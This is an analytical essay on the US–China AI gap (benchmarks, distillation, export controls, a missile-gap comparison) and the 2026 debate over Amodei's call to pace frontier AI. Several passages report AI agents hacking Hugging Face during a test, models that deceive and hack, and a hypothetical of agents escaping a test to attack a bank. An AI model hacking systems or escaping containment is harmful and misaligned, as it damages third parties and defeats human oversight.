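Percentages are a worse measure of the gap, because they mean very little on a scale with no natural zero. The Next Web (2026) puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, citing Stanford's annual AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Kimi K3's November score on Arena was 2.6% below the leader's. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the same votes would have produced a gap of 7.4%.

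### What the tests miss

Developers can train a model toward well-known tests, whether or not they mean to. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with two-month-old American models, rather than eight-month-old ones. In CAISI's testing, V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests measure different skills, so these scores don't prove that V4 Pro was trained toward the public test, but Epoch also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

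CAISI isn't neutral. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. The Decoder points out that CAISI's chart in May showed a widening gap, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant one. In CAISI's defense, it chose its tests before it saw the results. Its next report also put the gap at six months, down from eight, which an office trying to exaggerate the American lead would have had little reason to publish.

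An overall score also hides how uneven a model can be. Kimi K3 is a good example:

- On front-end code, the part of a website that users see, Arena's voters put it above every American model, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5.
- On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, it got about 39% right, while the best American models got close to 90% (The Decoder reports both results).
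- In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026).

Results on Moonshot's own tests fall in between. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 of these tests, and K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. In July, one could reasonably say that China had caught up in building websites but not in defending networks. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months.

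All of this covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic had Mythos in February 2026, two months before announcing it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from that spring, argues that the gap was under two months between public models but about six months if Mythos is included. The post assumes that Moonshot releases its models within a couple of weeks of finishing them. That is plausible for a company trying to win users, but outsiders can't check it.

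Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If he is right, part of K3's ability came from the competitor it is measured against, and distillation would help Moonshot follow Anthropic much more than overtake it. According to The Decoder, K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. Those results could also mean that Moonshot had too few chips or hadn't trained K3 to hack.

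### How long a lead lasts

DeepSeek's reply to OpenAI's reasoning models, R1, scored about 139 on Epoch's index in January 2025. That was above the 137 of o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, but OpenAI had released the full o1 in December 2024, and it scored about 143. A May 2025 update of R1 came within a point of the full o1, but by then OpenAI had o3, which scored about 147. No Chinese model passed o3 until January 2026.

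Epoch's data give similar dates for other American models:

| American model | Release | First Chinese model to pass it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |

The last two dates are shaky, because the Chinese models won by only one or two points, well within the margin of error.

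Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals copy a lead quickly, since each advantage disappears within about a year. But every model at the frontier through 2025 was still American, because American labs keep replacing their leading models with better ones. They would lose their overall lead if they slowed down and their rivals didn't.

A lead of a few months can still be useful. UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. Whether a lead this size could bring lasting dominance depends mostly on how much AI speeds up its own development.

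### Money, computing, electricity and people

American investors put $285.9 billion of private capital into AI in 2025 and Chinese investors $12.4 billion, according to the Stanford figures in The Next Web. That is 23 times as much money for a lead of some months. The comparison overstates Chinese efficiency, though, because the figures for private capital leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. The comparison is also out of date. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) describes a single funding round in October that was about as large as the Chinese total for 2025.

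Computing power is similarly unequal, but later developers can get the same result with much less of it. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while GPT-5 took about 11 times as many (6.6 × 10²⁵) and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, about 86 times as many (5 × 10²⁶). Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. Epoch labels its figures for the American models speculative, but they would have to be wildly wrong to eliminate the gaps.

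China has the advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and, according to The Next Web, invests far more in energy infrastructure. This could matter a great deal if China ever gets enough chips to use the power.

Researchers are the hardest input to compare. The Next Web reports that China leads in patents and publications and that the migration of AI talent to the United States has collapsed. Paper counts are a poor measure of who can train a frontier model, but the collapse in migration should worry the US government because American labs have long hired heavily from abroad, including from China.

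### What export controls have done

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 of them. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. The controls have therefore never completely cut China off from advanced American chips, though both their supporters and their critics tend to describe them that way.

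The case that export controls work starts with the computing figures above. Chinese labs train with far less computing power, and a lack of electricity isn't the reason. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips suggests that domestic substitutes weren't good enough in 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence says American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach and may give up some performance. Ahmed's November headline also listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs.

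The argument that the controls aren't working is that the gap hasn't grown. If they were steadily depriving Chinese labs of computing power, the labs should have fallen further behind as models needed more of it. By Epoch's measure, the lag was longest at the start, with GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before the controls began. On UK AISI's hacking tests, the lag shrank between 2025 and 2026. The shortage of computing power may also have pushed Chinese engineers toward the efficient methods that now make their models cheap.

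Neither argument settles whether the chip controls have worked, because nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have done with all the chips they wanted. The gap could have stayed constant because the controls did nothing, or because they held back a competitor that would otherwise have caught up. My best guess is that they have set back China's best models by some months and its capacity to run them by rather more, since clever training methods are less of a substitute for chips when running models. They haven't produced a widening lead, which a strategy of winning the race through chips would need.

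### Who leads by other measures

China leads in open models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) ranks Kimi K3 first a month later. China may also lead in the number of strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies against a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

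Chinese models are usually cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the comparison. One run of UK AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get nearly as far as Opus. CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's was cheaper on five of seven tests, and the difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

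Chinese policymakers most want AI to be widely used, Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026, but it's hard to tell how far they have got. Xinhua reported that 34 factories chosen as models in November had built over 1,000 AI agents and used more than 300 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) a day. A single run of the British hacking test can use 100 million tokens. If Xinhua's figure covers all 34 factories, as it seems to, together they use about as many tokens in a day as three runs of that size.

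China has a clearer lead in robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Many of these repeat fixed movements and need little AI, so the count is a better measure of automation than of AI. Still, a good model for controlling robots could be used on more machines in China than in any other country.

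Governments care most about military use, but it is also where there is the least public evidence. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wants a tougher line on Chinese AI, puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind. It says they are good enough to help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept the military from deploying them widely. American forces have used Claude since 2024. On this evidence the United States is ahead, but there are no comparable public court records about the Chinese army's software contracts, so it may be using AI more than is known.

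### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged a race like this before. In August 1958, ten months after Sputnik, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Analysts based this on what they thought Soviet factories could build, not on missiles anyone had seen. American spy planes hadn't found the missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could argue that they were hidden elsewhere.

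Satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number of missiles was four, the figure Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. The forecast of 500 was 125 times the true number, and the United States was ahead.

A program that starts because of a gap can continue after the gap turns out to be imaginary. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the next month Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the missile program. The country eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The false forecast wasn't the only cause, because Kennedy had other reasons for wanting the missiles, such as making the force harder to destroy in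 a first strike.

The comparison with AI is fair in one respect. In a 2026 Pew survey, more Americans said China was ahead in AI than said the United States was, much as many believed in a Soviet lead in 1960. People who want fewer rules or bigger budgets have a reason not to correct that belief.

The comparison with the missile gap fails in other respects. The Soviet Union hid its missiles, whereas Chinese companies put their best models online, where American officials can download and test them within days. The Soviet force was a tenth the size of the American one, while Chinese labs are close behind American ones. A missile does one thing, so counting missiles was a sensible way to compare the two forces once someone could see them. There is no equivalent count for AI, as Kimi K3's results show.

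A new missile gap is more likely to arise over labs' unreleased models and the number of chips they have to run them, because neither side can see the other's. An analyst who had to guess at these could easily repeat the mistake of the 1958 estimators, who reported what the rival could build instead of what it had built.

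## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the talks with China

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and the heads of several rival labs agreed with him the same day. On Sunday President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". By the end of November Trump had discussed AI with President Xi twice and the Democrats had won Congress, but neither country had agreed to a slowdown.

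Pressure had been building inside the labs for months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that a July letter signed by 1,134 people who work at the labs urged Washington to create ways to pace AI development. Days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

### What Amodei proposed

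In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test in July. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

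His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

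The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to whether or not anyone else did, and it asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so limits on speed needed the US government's help. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver, according to Stanciuc.

He wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on a "speed limit", according to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026). At a minimum, he said, neither country should use AI to develop biological weapons. That would add little to their formal commitments, since both have long belonged to the treaty that bans such weapons. He also wanted the United States to keep refusing to sell China advanced chips.

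Amodei wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn a lot from them, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

### Who agreed, and to what

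Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman went furthest, saying that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that Altman expected pacing to require a sacrifice and thought it worth making to keep confidence in American companies. A few days later, he wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping and that OpenAI wouldn't wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

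Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. It is easy to support a slower pace in general, but the specific promise that Anthropic made and OpenAI matched was to let evaluators in, which makes a slowdown easier to verify without slowing development.

### Two governments say no

Trump responded at his golf resort in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as conceding that "we can put guardrails", then blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". On Monday he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax". He also posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

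Trump would have had trouble getting China to join the plan even if he had embraced it. That Monday, China's foreign ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Forlini reports that many people in China saw the proposal as another attempt to preserve the American lead, like the limits on chip sales.

Leaders in Congress were more open but just as vague. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted "some guardrails" that would let the country keep its edge over China, and proposed a meeting of the industry's leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action to slow AI development. Superville and Tang note that neither offered concrete steps.

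### What the summit and the accord produced

Xi came to Washington less than two weeks after the essay, for a summit that *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes as "short on breakthroughs". The two governments still issued written statements on AI. The passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention slowing down, but they say that the two countries will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

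The two governments' statements differ slightly. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement still uses the term AI. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a good reason to treat a point as agreed only if both governments wrote it down.

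The incident channel could be useful even without a slowdown. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent that mistake, much as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was meant to prevent an accidental nuclear war. But a hotline only helps if officials trust what they hear on it, and it would not prevent the agents from escaping.

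On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and refers only vaguely to future laws. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

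Amodei signed and called it "a start". The president, who had called his warnings a hoax two weeks earlier, gave him something close to the evaluators he wanted, but without the legal requirement. Amodei did not get a limit on speed. In Basu's summary, the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

### Shenzhen and Manchester

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

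The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In 2024, by contrast, both governments said in their accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more decisions, but nobody can hold either country to it because neither has published it.

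On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

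The G20 is a sensible place to try this because the United States and China are both members, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the text. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A country would be more persuasive in asking others to accept independent checks if it already required them at home.

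The table separates what people have put in writing from what they have only said.

| Date (2026) | Promise or claim | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Anthropic will give outside evaluators employee-like access | Written promise by one company |
| September 12 | OpenAI will match this | Altman's public statement |
| September 25–26 | The US and China will hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel | Written statements by both governments |
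| September 29 | Six companies support controls, audits and board oversight | Signed document, voluntary |
| November | The US and China need "joint guardrails" | Trump's remark |
| November | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remark |
| November 30 | Countries should agree on a Manchester Compact | British proposal |

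### The case for refusing

The argument against a slowdown is stronger than Trump's remarks make it sound. Most careful estimates put Chinese models only four to eight months behind American ones, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If the lead is six months and American labs drop to half speed while Chinese labs continue as before, the lead would be gone after a year, because the Americans would have made six months of progress and the Chinese twelve. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last two years.

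If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn a lot from American models. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but that is true only if China also slows down or a chip shortage holds it back, and he can't be sure of either.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had made a broader case in August. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that required testing would "create long queues" and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", since Beijing wouldn't accept similar limits. He added that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while the administration thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". People who fear their own government have reason to take the point about centralizing seriously, since an agency that could set the pace for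 every lab would have great power over all of them.

Fortune's writer answered with a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI does. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, which is a fair answer to the worry that rules kill competition, but those restaurants don't compete with a foreign rival that avoids the rules.

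Sacks also argued in September that the labs didn't need anyone's permission. If they didn't want superintelligence, he wrote, they could "agree not to build it". He was right about evaluators, where Anthropic had already acted alone, but wrong about a joint slowdown. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to one that doesn't, and companies that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust case. The government could remove that risk, so its refusal to help is one of the reasons the labs keep racing.

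### Why Trump said no

Trump's belief in the race looks sincere, because he has acted on it consistently. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* traces this belief from an order in his first week back in office, which directed officials to end Biden's measures on advanced AI, to the July 2025 action plan, which describes a race for "global dominance". In May 2026 he delayed his own order on early access to models for the same reason.

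But the race doesn't explain everything Trump said or did, and his disbelief in the warnings probably matters as much. In December 2025 he said he would let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, which he would hardly do if he thought AI would decide everything. He also had no need to call the danger a hoax if he thought it was real but losing was worse.

Trump turned down the companies that build the models, so simple deference to the industry doesn't explain his decision. But other businesses wanted speed, and Huang, whose company sells the chips, has dismissed the risks as overblown. Trump also has a political stake in the boom, and tells communities that data centers will bring them jobs and lower taxes. A commercial motive is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

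Distrust of the people giving the warning affected the tone of the response. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Trump told Huang's audience that whatever "Dario" had said wouldn't stop American progress. Garekar reports that Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would protect Anthropic from newer rivals, and suggested that the labs also feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

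People with very different politics shared some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also objects to leaving so much power with Amodei. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the letter was an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead".

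Anthropic did gain from looking responsible, and in November it held the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. But self-interest can't easily explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since a rule that kept the labs in their current order would have hurt them if Anthropic was ahead. A warning can also be correct even if the person giving it stands to gain, so Amodei's motives are more a reason to want outside evaluators than to ignore him.

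The best argument against promising China a slowdown is that a deal might be impossible to verify. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser whom Forlini interviewed, thought an agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries hadn't settled even the role of government or which models to test. But Trump doesn't seem to have relied on this argument that weekend, and it can't explain his response to the parts of the plan that required nothing of China.

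### Does talk of a race create one?

Some scholars think phrases like "whoever wins AI wins" are themselves harmful. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) separate the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argue that race talk makes careful public debate harder, because caution starts to look like helping the enemy, and that it can start a real race by convincing each country that the other is already racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence and that American leaders could cause one if they acted as if it were real.

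The events of September give some support to the worry about debate. When reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, he talked about China instead. Johnson did much the same. But Amodei, who was arguing for caution, also used the language of the race. He wrote in September that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that both sides of the American argument want China to lose the race.

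The United States and China are competing over AI whether or not politicians call it a race. Washington restricts chip sales, Beijing limits where its researchers can travel, and Chinese labs release models within months of their American rivals. Xi also has reasons to compete that don't depend on American speeches. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to shift the balance of technological power.

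The reply is strong against anyone who thinks the race is only words, but ÓhÉigeartaigh makes the narrower claim that race talk could turn hard competition in AI into a more dangerous contest, in which countries try to dominate each other through superintelligence. Game theory offers some support, since in a stag hunt a country races only because it expects its rival to. Direct evidence is hard to find because nobody can observe how the last decade would have gone if leaders had spoken differently. The effects of race talk also have limits, since it didn't stop Trump from agreeing to a dialogue with Xi less than two weeks after his remarks in Ireland.

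### Voters and the next Congress

Public opinion didn't change Trump's mind about a slowdown. Zapler (2026), in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, reports that 57% of Americans gave him poor marks for his handling of AI, up 7 points since March, while 23% approved. Only 11% wanted a data center in their own community. Opinion was against him before and after he called the warnings a hoax, but he kept praising AI and data centers.

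It may have had more to do with the accord, which he announced five weeks before the midterm elections. But Basu presents the accord as a response to a series of AI safety failures, and the labs had just asked for help. All three pressures came in the same month, so there is no way to tell how much the voters contributed.

Elections gave the public a more direct way to express its concerns. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November, and AI was a new issue in many campaigns. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the subjects that candidates of both parties raised: job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. These are mostly problems that people could see in their own homes, and the list doesn't include government surveillance or the race with China.

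AI probably didn't decide who won Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the issue seemed to sway votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Zapler cites an August poll in which 48% said the cost of living would matter most to their vote. Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring safety did well. These results could matter more than the votes AI swayed, because politicians who expected the industry's money to defeat them now have less reason to fear it.

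The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects AI to top its agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress will have at least one detailed proposal to consider, the law Amodei outlined in his November essay, which would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, and would pace frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic says it has already begun working with embedded evaluators, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

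According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and Democrats can't reach two-thirds without Republican votes. Rules on children's chatbots or electricity bills could probably win those votes. A limit on how fast American labs may improve their models would be much harder to pass, since Republicans like Johnson have already said they won't give up the lead over China.
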